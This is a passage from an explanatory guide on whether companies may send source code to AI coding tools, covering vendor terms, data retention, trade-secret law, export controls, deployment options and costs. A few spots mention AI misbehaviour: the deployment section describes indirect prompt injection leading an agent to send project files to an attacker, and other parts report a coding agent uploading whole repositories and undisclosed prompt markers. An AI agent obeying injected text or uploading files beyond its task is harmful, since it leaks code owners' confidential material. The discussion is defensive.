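Suppose the payroll company pays for Copilot Business, but one of its developers signs in at work with a personal Copilot Pro subscription. Whether the business plan keeps the company's code out of training depends on where the code is stored and whose account the developer is using, which the company may not realize.

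GitHub said in its announcement that it does not use interaction data from "enterprise-owned repositories". In the discussion of its FAQ, it went further, saying that it does not train on the contents of any paid organisation's repositories, whichever plan the user has. It also said that it excludes all interaction data from accounts that belong to a paid organisation or work with one as an outside collaborator. If the payroll company keeps its code in a paid organisation on GitHub and has added the developer's account, either exclusion should keep the code out of training.

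These exemptions leave gaps. A company that stores its code on its own server or with another host may have no paid GitHub organisation, in which case GitHub would see its developer as an ordinary Pro user. The same goes for a freelancer who receives a client's project as a zip file. Copilot also works in folders not connected to any repository, where GitHub has no obvious way to tell whose code it is.

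GitHub's promise to exempt an employer's repository from training when it is opened under a personal licence is also legally weak. The promise appears in the announcement and FAQ. The terms exempt people whose use falls under a customer agreement or volume licence, but their clause on training contains no exemption for such a repository. Under the terms, they and the privacy statement form the complete agreement and replace any other communications about the same matters. GitHub may well keep its word, and regulators can act against companies that mislead the public, but the payroll company would rather have the promise in a contract that it has signed itself.

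A developer who accepts the individual terms grants GitHub a licence over code that belongs to their employer, normally without the authority to do so. Opting out avoids the grant, but the employer can't see or lock that setting on a personal account. It can do both on an account it provides, because GitHub then handles most personal data on the employer's instructions and lets the employer manage the privacy settings.

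Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires staff to use university-managed licences when they use Copilot on code that the university owns or sponsors. It allows a personal plan only if the user has turned training off and obtained written approval beforehand. The approval means that somebody at the university knows about the account, but the university still has to trust the user's word that training is off.

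### Zero data retention and its exceptions

A company that wants to stop the vendor from storing its code, as well as training on it, needs zero data retention. Vendors generally offer this only to business customers, often on request, and only for some products.

Contracts that promise zero data retention can still contain exceptions, including one for investigating abuse. Vendors watch for customers who use a model to write malware, for example, and some keep recent requests so that staff can investigate. OpenAI ordinarily stores such logs for its API for up to 30 days, but customers approved for zero retention can have their content left out. Anthropic's terms in 2025 allowed it to keep the results of its automated safety checks even under zero data retention, and to keep content where this was necessary to comply with the law or combat misuse. A company should ask what triggers each exception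 and how long the vendor then keeps the material.

Some features also need storage. The vendor has to save a chat history for a developer to reopen it next week, and it has to save the work of an agent that runs on its computers after the developer has closed the laptop. GitHub says this is why it keeps prompts and suggestions when developers use Copilot Chat on its website. According to Microsoft, prompts that business customers send from a code editor are not stored, but data on how they use the tool is kept for two years. So a developer's question about the overtime function may not be stored if it is asked in the editor, but may be kept for a long time if it is asked on the website.

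On 28 August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that, no earlier than 28 September, it would merge Copilot Chat on its website and in its mobile app with its cloud agent. It would then keep chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days. The change also affects business customers, and GitHub said it would turn on the merged product by default. Administrators who opt out lose Copilot on the website and in the mobile app.

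Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot-Umbau*, explains why this is a nuisance for German companies that keep the records data-protection law expects of them. A 28-day limit fits into a deletion policy, but "life of the account" doesn't unless the company sets its own limit. Developers also paste error messages into chats, and sometimes customer data from test cases. Cornelißen observes that a company that ignored the notice would get permanent storage without having decided on it. For the payroll company, whose test cases may contain salaries, this storage could matter more than training.

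The choice of model can also change the terms. When Copilot added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, GitHub (2026) noted that the model requires data retention by default. GitHub left the model off for Business and Enterprise customers until an administrator enables it, which is the right default. But an administrator who sees only a new name in a list of models and requests from developers could easily enable it and give up a protection the company had paid for.

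Courts can also override a vendor's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles and feared losing it as users deleted their chats. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Until then, OpenAI had normally erased deleted chats within 30 days.

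OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but the district judge upheld the order in June. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already saved. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed.

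ChatGPT Team was a business plan, and OpenAI did not train on its data by default. But the court order concerned storage, so that default did not protect a Team customer who had deleted a chat containing source code. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI said the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise either. A court order is the exception a customer is least able to negotiate away, and the best defence is for the vendor not to hold the data.

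### When the vendor changes hands

A company chooses a vendor partly for who runs it, but the vendor may later be sold. The contract usually survives the sale, but the new owner may want to use the data differently and can exercise any right the old owner had to amend the terms. GitHub's terms allow it to transfer the agreement to any person or entity without the user's consent, which is not unusual in consumer terms.

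If a vendor is sold, more companies may be able to receive its customers' code, even if the wording of its terms stays the same. Suppose the terms bar the vendor from sharing code with third parties but let it share code with affiliates. A rival AI company that buys the vendor becomes an affiliate, so the vendor may then share the code with it.

Cursor is the main recent example. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, which trains the Grok models and whose coding agent had uploaded whole repositories a month earlier. Customers who had chosen Cursor as an independent editor now had a supplier that belonged to a model developer.

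On 17 August Cursor began to roll out Origin, a service for hosting code. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that it was on by default for paid plans and that Cursor had published no data terms for it. Users still had to connect a GitHub organisation and choose repositories before Cursor copied any code, and GitHub remained the main home of projects that had started there. But anyone who did this in the first week gave Cursor whole repositories without knowing how long it would keep them or whether it might train on them. When a new feature has no published terms, a company should not assume that the promises made for older features cover it.

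A more serious allegation remains unproven. In the weeks before August, Cursor was developing a personal AI agent called Grok Bot for SpaceX's AI unit. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem during this work, and that staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX. Cursor's sale to SpaceX had not yet closed, so any such data would have gone to a separate company. The report is one outlet's account of an internal inquiry, and it doesn't establish that customers' source code left Cursor.

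Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November, citing earlier contract disputes with Elon Musk's companies. It extended the deadline when that date came, then reversed the decision on 2 December under a new agreement with SpaceX. The models stayed available throughout. Had OpenAI gone ahead, developers could still have used its models in Cursor with their own API keys, but they would have done so under OpenAI's API terms, with different storage rules from the ones their employer had approved.

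OpenAI said that the new agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs. Those protections are for OpenAI, which presumably does not want a competitor to train on those outputs. Customers still depend on their own contracts with SpaceX to protect the code they send in. A company negotiating a contract like this can ask for notice of any change of ownership, and for the right to leave and have its data deleted before the new owner takes over.

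## Checking whether the code may be disclosed at all

A good contract with an AI vendor doesn't help if the company had no right to send the code. Trade-secret law, promises to clients, data-protection law and export controls can all restrict what a company sends, and the vendor can't waive any of them.

### What makes code a trade secret

In US law, a trade secret can be almost any kind of business or technical information, and the U.S. Code (2021) expressly includes "programs, or codes". The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, lists three requirements. The information must actually be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because it is secret.

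The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has much the same test. It also covers information that is secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a program may qualify as a whole even if its parts are familiar.

A lot of code fails these tests. If the payroll company's overtime function applies a published formula in the obvious way, a competitor gains little by seeing it. A system that reconciles hundreds of union agreements, built up over years of corrections, is much more likely to pass. Code that runs in customers' browsers is hardly secret, since any visitor can download it.

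Competitors may also work out a secret themselves. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that independent development and reverse engineering are generally lawful, and that AI may reduce the value of some secrets by making them easier to replicate. A company can't prevent this by refusing AI tools, because its competitors can still use them.

Neither definition lists the steps an owner must take. Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* notes that companies in the EU have had to look to national court decisions for guidance. For source code, the usual measures are private repositories, access limited to people who need it, access logs and confidentiality agreements with staff. The owner may still show the code to outsiders, such as consultants, if they have a duty to keep it confidential.

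### Whether an AI service destroys secrecy

Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, warns that creating something valuable with an AI tool can undermine its protection. This is true of some accounts, but little case law supports it.

Only one court appears to have ruled directly on trade secrets entered into an AI tool. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, sued OpenAI in July 2025, alleging that it had taken "protocols and frameworks" she had developed in ChatGPT and turned them into products. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed her claims in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc* without allowing her to amend them, because she had described no measures to keep the frameworks secret and had shared them with OpenAI by using ChatGPT. The court applied a 1984 Supreme Court rule that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect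 it loses the right to it.

Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output, but the court said ownership was irrelevant because the claim required secrecy. She also argued that the terms were coercive. The court held that she had consented to disclosure by accepting them, whether or not that consent would be enforceable as a contract.

The ruling is bad news for anyone who pastes valuable code into a consumer account, but it is a poor guide to most companies' position. The court did not weigh evidence of precautions, because Trinidad had alleged none, and it had no business contract to consider. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, though in November *員工擅自將營業秘密輸入 ChatGPT 法院判恐失保密保護* (葉, 2026) still described it as the leading case.

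Lawyers often cite a second decision, *United States v. Heppner*, alongside it. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude. According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026), one reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on the conversations and disclose them to others. That reasoning could also apply to trade secrets. But privilege also requires a lawyer, and Claude isn't one, so the defendant would probably have lost the privilege claim even under a stricter privacy policy.

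Other judges have been less strict. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), rejected the idea that passing information through a third party forfeits all privacy, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a Michigan court in February. Both cases concerned material that people had prepared for a lawsuit, which loses protection only if they disclose it to an opponent or make it likely that an opponent will get it. The rulings therefore don't show that a trade secret would remain protected after being shared with a third party.

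In *Munir*, a 2026 immigration case, a British tribunal judge said that putting client documents into ChatGPT placed them "on the internet in the public domain", according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. DAC Beachcroft notes that the remark did not decide the appeal, and Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that lawyers should read it in light of what happens to an uploaded document. The remark is wrong about the technology, since ChatGPT doesn't put what users type on a public web page. But under American trade secret law, an owner can lose a secret by giving it to a single company that has no duty to protect it.

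How many people then see the material is a separate question. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies' staff review millions of conversations without consent. The users have not yet proved this.

### Consumer accounts, business contracts and code hosting

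Sharing code through a consumer account that permits training is the hardest to defend, because the vendor may use the code for its own purposes and has not promised to keep it secret.

Often, though, an employee sends the code without asking the company. 葉 describes a lawsuit in Connecticut in which an employee had used Otter.ai, a transcription service, to record confidential meetings without permission, and the company asked the court for an injunction to recover the information. If a developer at the payroll company breaks a clear and enforced ban on personal accounts, the company can still argue that its measures were reasonable. Its case would be much weaker if it had no rule, or knew that everyone ignored it. One pasted function doesn't reveal the rest of the program, although an agent on the same account might send most of it.

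Code covered by a business contract that requires confidentiality and forbids training has a good chance of remaining secret. IPWatchdog compares such a contract to a non-disclosure agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure to protect secrecy. No court appears to have ruled on the comparison yet.

Ordinary code hosting supports it, too. Many companies keep their source code on GitHub or a similar service. The host's staff can open private repositories in some circumstances, but its terms promise confidentiality. If a company can store its whole program there and still call it secret, sending parts of it to an AI vendor with equally strong duties probably shouldn't change that. The AI vendor may create more copies, in logs and at the company that runs the model, so the contract has to cover those as well.

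The word "business" in a product's name proves nothing. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* warns that several products sold to businesses offer no more legal protection than consumer services. The Colorado court's order is a more useful yardstick. *Morgan* was an employment case in which both sides used AI, and the judge had to decide when they could put each other's confidential documents into it. Her order allows this only if:

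- the vendor's contract forbids it to store or use inputs to train or improve its model
- the vendor may pass inputs on only where this is essential to the service, and only to companies with equally strict duties
- the user can have all confidential information deleted on request
- the user keeps written proof of these terms.

The judge expected these conditions to rule out most, if not all, mainstream tools that are free or cheap. The conditions apply to documents in one lawsuit, so a contract that meets them won't necessarily satisfy a court in a trade-secret case. According to IPWatchdog, courts will probably also look at who had access to the tool, what the company's policy allowed and whether the company trained its staff. An opponent could also argue that the company's protections were inadequate because its zero-data-retention contract had exceptions, such as storing data to investigate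 abuse.

When a company is deciding about its own code, secrecy is a good reason to avoid consumer accounts but a weak reason to refuse all hosted models.

### Client contracts and non-disclosure agreements

Developers have less freedom to disclose code that belongs to someone else. Sending it to an AI vendor can breach a non-disclosure agreement even if the vendor deletes it immediately and no harm follows. The agreement can cover anything the client calls confidential, even if it isn't a trade secret.

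Few older agreements mention AI, so the answer usually depends on more general clauses. Many agreements allow disclosure only to the contractor's own employees, which excludes an AI vendor. Others also allow disclosure to subcontractors, but only if the client consents in writing or the subcontractor accepts the same duties. The vendor's standard terms may be less strict than the client's, and if the vendor uses another company to run the model, that company needs to be covered too. Clauses on location can rule out a service that processes requests in another country.

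Agreements often require the contractor to return or destroy the client's material when the work ends. A contractor can't promise this if the vendor keeps logs for a fixed period or has trained on the code.

The Colorado case suggests how a court might read an agreement that doesn't mention AI. An earlier order in the case banned disclosing confidential information "in any fashion", apart from listed exceptions. The judge noted that sending such information to an AI provider that stores it for its own purposes might already violate that order. A court order isn't a contract, but a client could make the same argument about a broadly worded agreement.

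It helps a contractor's case if the client knew about and accepted the contractor's use of cloud email and code hosting, but an agreement that permits a named host doesn't automatically permit other cloud companies. The safest course is to ask the client for written permission that names the tool, the type of account and the code it may read. A contractor who discloses a client's trade secret without permission may face a claim for misappropriation as well as breach of contract.

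Some clients will refuse to let their code be disclosed on any terms. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a Kansas case that Akin Gump describes, the court banned the use of public AI tools on every document the parties exchanged, including those not marked confidential. It reasoned that getting data back after a public tool had trained on it was "practically impossible". A client with the same worry could write an equally broad ban into its contract.

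### Personal data in code and test files

The Kansas court also cited privacy law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Source code repositories contain personal data. Git records the name and email address of everyone who commits a change, developers mention colleagues in comments, and test files sometimes contain copies of real customer records.

If an agent could send salaries from the payroll company's test files to the vendor, the company needs a lawful basis under the GDPR and normally a contract requiring the vendor to act only on the company's instructions. It also needs safeguards if the data leaves the EU for a country whose data protection the EU doesn't recognise as adequate. A developer's personal account is unlikely to meet these requirements.

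Removing the names may not be enough, because a salary and job title can still identify someone in a small office. Invented test data avoids the problem and works just as well for the overtime calculation.

### Which code export control covers

Export control restricts far less code than client contracts do, but a violation can be a crime. The United States has two main sets of rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and the software directly related to them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other American goods, software and technology, including items with both civilian and military uses. Other countries have their own controls.

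The rules treat different kinds of code very differently:

- Published open-source code is mostly outside the EAR, with special conditions for some encryption code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers both.
- Ordinary business software, such as a payroll program, is usually subject to the EAR but needs no licence for most countries and customers.
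- Unpublished encryption code has its own category. Under an exception called ENC, companies may send some of it to private firms without first asking the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify it.
- Code for certain sensors, spacecraft or nuclear equipment may need a licence, depending on what it does, where it goes and who receives it.
- Code for weapons and other military equipment generally falls under ITAR, and sending it to a foreign person usually requires approval.

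Most developers therefore face little risk from export controls, provided they don't send code to embargoed countries or to people and companies on the government's restricted lists.

Showing controlled source code to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status. If an engineer on a work visa at a Californian AI vendor opens a controlled file while investigating a fault, the vendor may need a licence. The rules cover technical information as well as code, so a developer can also break them by describing a controlled design in a prompt.

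### Why the encryption exemption doesn't cover a hosted model

Section 734.18 of the EAR and section 120.54 of ITAR exempt some encrypted transfers. Under them, sending or storing unclassified code abroad isn't an export if the code stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption is strong enough, the sender gives no third party the means of decryption, and nobody intentionally stores the code in Russia or certain other countries. According to JD Supra, ITAR requires encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government specification, or offers protection at least comparable to 128-bit AES, a common encryption method.

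A company can use this exemption to keep an encrypted backup on a foreign server, as long as it alone holds the key. A hosted model is different because the vendor's computers have to decrypt the code before the model can read it.

A vendor could argue that it is the intended recipient, not a third party, but ITAR limits who counts as an intended recipient. According to FindLaw's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, it must be the sender, a US person in the United States or somebody authorised to receive the data. An American vendor might qualify, but the exemption would cover only the transfer to the vendor. Sending the code on to a data centre abroad or showing it to foreign staff would have to be assessed separately.

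A transfer outside the exemption is not always an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* also excludes software that one person in the United States sends to another who is not a foreign person. A company could send EAR-controlled code to an American vendor that processes it only on US servers and lets only US persons read it. Standard commercial terms seldom promise either, so the company would need a service designed for controlled data. Zero data retention does not replace these restrictions, because an export occurs when the code arrives, even if the vendor deletes it immediately.

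Classified code must stay on systems that the government has approved for it. Defence contracts often also restrict which cloud services may hold unclassified material, so a vendor that complies with export controls may still be unsuitable.

### Sorting one contractor's code

Suppose a small American contractor has three projects on its computers. One is its own unpublished testing framework. Another is the payroll company's overtime system, which it holds under an agreement that allows disclosure only to the contractor's employees. The third is ITAR-covered software that steers a military radar antenna. The contractor also has a business contract with an AI vendor that forbids training, imposes confidentiality and allows deletion on request.

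| Code | Consumer account that permits training | Hosted model under the business contract | Model on the contractor's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own framework | Only parts it would be willing to publish | Yes, without passwords or personal data | Yes |
| The payroll company's system | No | Only with the client's written permission | Yes, unless the client forbids AI |
| Radar software | No | No, unless the vendor guarantees US servers and US persons, and the defence contract allows it | Yes, if the defence contract allows it and only authorised people have access |

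The contractor can decide alone only about its own framework. The payroll company might well agree to the business contract, because the contract meets the conditions from the Colorado case, but until the company agrees, the contractor has to keep the overtime system away from the hosted model. For the radar software, the client's permission would not be enough, because a client can't waive export control.

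Running a model locally avoids disclosing the code to a vendor, but the other restrictions still apply. If one of the contractor's developers is a foreign national without authorisation, that developer can't work on the radar code, whether or not they use an AI tool.

The contractor also has to keep the projects in separate accounts or on separate machines. An agent that starts in a folder containing all three could read the radar code while looking for an example to use in the testing framework. The version of Grok Build that cereblab tested might have uploaded all three projects.

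Copied passages need the same care as the project they came from. If a developer pastes a function from the overtime system into the testing framework, the client's agreement still covers it, and the contractor can no longer treat the whole framework as its own. Error messages, test results and design notes need the same care because they can reveal restricted material even when the source file is not copied.

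## Choosing a deployment and writing the company's rules

Once a company knows which of its code it may disclose, it can decide where the model should run, and it can choose differently for different code. The payroll company could use a vendor's model for its own code and keep a client's code on a machine in its building.

### Six deployments

The table runs from the least control to the most.

| Deployment | Who can read the code | Worry it removes | Worry that remains | Quality, money and upkeep |
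|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account | The vendor, its contractors and perhaps its affiliates | None, unless the developer opts out of training | Training, long storage, settings the employer can't see | Best models; free or cheap; no upkeep |
| Business plan | The vendor and its contractors, for limited purposes | Training by default | Stored logs, court orders, new terms or owners | Best models; a fee per developer, often plus usage; some administration |
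| Business plan with zero data retention | The vendor while it answers, and later under the exceptions | Most stored copies | The disclosure itself, and the exceptions | Mostly the same models, fewer features; negotiation |
| Model in the company's own cloud account | The cloud provider, in principle | Often, disclosure to the model's developer | Trust in the cloud provider, badly set access rights | Many of the best models; usage fees; part of an engineer's time |
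| Open-weight model on the company's own servers | The company's staff | Disclosure to a model vendor | Intruders, the company's own logs, tools that contact the internet | Weaker models; hardware and specialist staff |
| Offline installation | Staff with access to the isolated network | Code leaving over the internet | Insiders and removable drives | Weaker and often older models; every update by hand |

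All six leave open whether the model's output copies somebody else's code.

Moving developers from personal accounts to a business plan is usually the cheapest improvement. They keep the same models, and the company gains a contract and control of the settings. But eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border and police databases, cautions in *Generative AI in Software Development* that vendors may store logs and telemetry containing prompts and snippets of code, and may later train on them, even though business customers can opt out of training. The agency names no vendor that does this, so the warning is most useful as a question to ask the vendor before signing.

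A company can also use a model through its own account with a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The provider runs the model, and the model's developer often receives no prompts. The company has to check this for each model, since some developers require data retention, as Anthropic does by default for Claude Fable 5.2 in Copilot. This makes most sense for a company that already keeps its repositories with the same provider, because the provider could already read most of what the prompts would contain.

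A company can also run an open-weight model in the same cloud account by renting machines with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models) and installing the model itself. The cloud provider still controls the hardware, but no vendor handles the requests in normal operation.

### Running a model on the company's own servers

To run its own model, the company downloads the parameters, loads them onto a server with enough GPU memory and starts a program that accepts requests over the office network. Developers then set their coding tool to send requests to that server instead of a vendor's.

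The memory needed for a model's parameters is their number multiplied by the size of each one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 GB. A server with eight GPUs of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB, so the model fits, but only 128 GB remains for the requests in progress. That can be too little, because each active agent needs memory for its own long context. Storing the parameters at half a byte each reduces their memory to about 500 GB and leaves more than 600 GB for requests, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, needs about 15 GB and fits on a good workstation, but it is much less capable.

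Code can still leave the building when the model runs on site, because the coding tool is a separate program, often from a vendor, and may send telemetry or upload files whichever model it uses. Grok Build's uploads in July went through a channel separate from its requests to the model. The company should therefore repeat the traffic test with its own model connected and block every outside address the tool doesn't need.

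Some vendors sell packaged coding assistants that companies can install on their own premises so that source code doesn't reach outside services. eu-LISA gives Tabnine as an example. A packaged product saves work, but the company depends on the vendor for updates and may have a smaller choice of models.

An agent with internet access can leak code even when the tool works properly. eu-LISA describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or other material that the agent reads. The model may follow them as if they came from the developer and send project files to the attacker. A local model is no safer against this attack than a hosted one, and a company that restricts it less because it is "internal" may be worse off.

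An offline installation prevents the agent from sending code out over the internet. It also stops the agent from downloading libraries or looking up current documentation, so staff have to check copies and bring them in, as they do with new models. For classified or export-controlled code, a company may have no other lawful way to use AI, but the extra work would be hard to justify for an ordinary payroll program.

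### How much quality a company gives up

Open-weight models are good enough for a lot of everyday programming but still weaker than the best hosted ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted model passes 80% of the tasks in a coding test and an open-weight model passes 60% at a tenth of the cost.

The gap looks larger if one counts failures. The open-weight model fails 40 tasks in 100 and the hosted one fails 20, so developers have to fix or redo twice as many. If an attempt costs $1 with the hosted model and 10 cents with the open-weight one, the open-weight model is still much cheaper per solved task, at about 17 cents (0.10 ÷ 0.60) compared with $1.25 (1 ÷ 0.80). But that calculation leaves out the time a developer spends noticing that the code is wrong, and in most countries an hour of a developer's time costs far more than a model's attempt at a task.

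Published test scores are a rough guide to the real gap. The tasks may not resemble the payroll company's, and eu-LISA warns that models may have been trained on code that also appears in the tests. A company can get a better estimate in a week or two by collecting 50 bugs that its developers have already fixed, giving each model the code as it was before the fix, and counting how many repairs pass the company's tests. If it hasn't yet approved a hosted model, it can test one on invented or publishable code.

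### What 50 developers would cost

Suppose the payroll company has 50 developers and wants to compare a hosted business plan with an open-weight model on its own server. The amounts below are illustrative assumptions, which the company would replace with quotes from its suppliers.

A year of the hosted plan for fifty developers costs 600 (50 × 12) times the average monthly charge per developer, including usage.

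The server has more parts:

- One eight-GPU server for $400,000, written off over four years: $100,000 a year.
- Electricity at an average of 10 kW and $0.20 per kWh: 10 × 8,760 × 0.20 ≈ $17,500.
- Rack space, cooling, spare parts and support: $22,500.
- Half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year: $100,000.
- Total: $240,000 a year, or $400 per developer per month.

| Average hosted charge per developer per month | Hosted plan, per year | Own server, per year | Cheaper option |
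|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $24,000 | $240,000 | Hosted, by $216,000 |
| $100 | $60,000 | $240,000 | Hosted, by $180,000 |
| $400 | $240,000 | $240,000 | Neither |
| $1,000 | $600,000 | $240,000 | Own server, by $360,000 |

With these figures, the server pays for itself only if the company would otherwise spend more than $400 per developer per month. With only one server, the company has no model when that server breaks down. A second server raises the total to $380,000 a year and the break-even point to about $633 per developer per month.

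A fixed fee for light use may be far below that, but agents can use a great deal. BriefTea's *Meta and Microsoft cut employee use of Anthropic's Claude AI* reports that Microsoft's cloud and AI group lowered its monthly limit on AI spending per employee from $100,000 to about $10,000. A limit at one of the world's largest software companies is weak evidence of average spending, but if all 50 of the payroll company's developers reached the lower one, their AI use would cost about $6 million a year. Meta responded to rising costs with real-time tracking of usage, budgets and automatic alerts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026). A small company with usage-based billing needs at least a spending limit.

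Heavy use doesn't automatically favour the server, because one machine can answer only so many requests at once. If all 50 developers run several agents each, they may have to wait, or the company may have to buy more hardware. But developers who work ten hours a day, 22 days a month, use the server for only 220 of about 730 hours, so it sits mostly idle for the other 70% of the time. Vendors avoid much of this waste by sharing their machines among many customers. Renting cloud GPUs is a reasonable compromise if the company reliably switches them off in the evening.

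The model's quality can matter more than any of these costs. If each developer costs $150,000 a year, the team costs $7.5 million. If a hosted model costs $100 a month per developer, the company's own server costs $180,000 a year more, or 2.4% of the cost of the team. If the company's own model is weaker and wastes an hour of each developer's week, the lost time costs about as much again. So a company of this size will rarely save money by hosting its own model, unless its developers use agents very heavily. Hosting the model does give the company control, so it should do this for the code that needs it.

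The payroll company could therefore use a business plan for most of its code and buy one workstation to run a smaller model for the two or three developers who work on restricted client code. It would avoid most of the $240,000, but those developers would have a noticeably worse assistant.

### Why four large companies restricted AI tools

Samsung's was the only one of the four best-known company restrictions on AI tools that was mainly about the safety of source code, although news reports often present such bans as proof that the tools are unsafe for it.

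| Company | Restriction | Reported reason | What staff could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, May 2023 | Generative AI on company devices; no company information in such tools elsewhere | Source code uploaded to ChatGPT, data that Samsung couldn't retrieve | An internal tool, then in development |
| Meta, from May 2026 | Limits on Claude Code and Codex in one division | Rivals' output entering Meta's training data | The same tools for permitted work |
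| Alibaba, July 2026 | Claude Code and other Anthropic products | Alleged backdoors | Qoder, Alibaba's own tool |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | Coding agents for most traders and bankers | Productivity and risk | An in-house assistant; engineers kept the agents |

Samsung banned AI chatbots after engineers in its Device Solutions division, which makes chips, put sensitive information into ChatGPT on three occasions, Jo (2023) reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*. In a memo obtained by Bloomberg and reported by The Japan Times (2023), Samsung said it feared that data sent to such services would be stored on outside servers, be hard to retrieve and delete, and be shown to other users. It was unclear what the leaked code contained. In a staff survey the month before, 65% of respondents had called the services a security risk.

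Samsung said the ban was temporary while it worked on a secure way to use the tools, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Three years later, in 2026, its Device eXperience division, which makes phones and home appliances, adopted ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude after a trial with 2,500 employees, Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday* reports. Samsung also made ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, available to every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea, according to AI News, presumably including the chip engineers whose uploads had led to the ban.

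Before Samsung's 2023 ban, its engineers had been pasting code into a chatbot without data protection, access management or security controls. Samsung has since ended the ban and now has business products that include these protections. This doesn't show that its fears in 2023 were wrong, but anyone who cites the ban as evidence against all hosted models is leaving out the later change.

Meta was concerned about the tools' output. It is building its own coding tool, MetaCode, and wants to avoid distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) explains that engineers who rely on rival tools while building a replacement could accidentally cause distillation and breach the rivals' terms. The Information's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex*, the original report,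 quotes a memo in which Meta told teams to pause some tasks because a leak into its training data could cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

Meta's restriction on Claude Code and Codex is narrower than some headlines suggest. The headline of CBINEWS's *Meta 严禁内部工程师使用 Claude 与 Codex* (2026) announces a strict ban, but the article describes limits and paused tasks. According to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*, engineers may not use AI output to create test tasks or for code analysis, and a human still has to review the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing systems.

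Few companies are in Meta's position, but some may come close without noticing. If the payroll company used thousands of Claude's answers to train a small model to answer its customers' questions, it would need to check whether Anthropic might regard that model as a competing product. Zero data retention wouldn't help, because the restriction applies to what the customer does with the output.

Meta has since cut its use of Claude Code far more, from about 60,000 users to 30,000, according to Kanchwala in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*. Microsoft cut its planned $1 billion annual spending on Anthropic's technology by a third. Both companies are directing staff towards their own tools, and cost is a large part of the reason, so these cuts shouldn't be counted as legal refusals.

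Alibaba's motive is harder to establish. Baptista and Pan (2026) cite one unnamed source in *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks* (a backdoor is a hidden way into a system), and Alibaba didn't respond to them. An insider told Caixin that Alibaba had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and told employees to uninstall Anthropic's products from 10 July and switch to Qoder (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026).

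Days earlier, developers had found that Claude Code checked details such as a user's time zone and proxy settings, and put subtle markers into prompts sent to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee called this an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropics coding tool source says*. Such markers help Anthropic recognise users but don't give it control of their machines, so "backdoor" seems too strong a word for what the developers described. Still, a company has good reason to distrust undisclosed functions in a program that can read its files and run commands.

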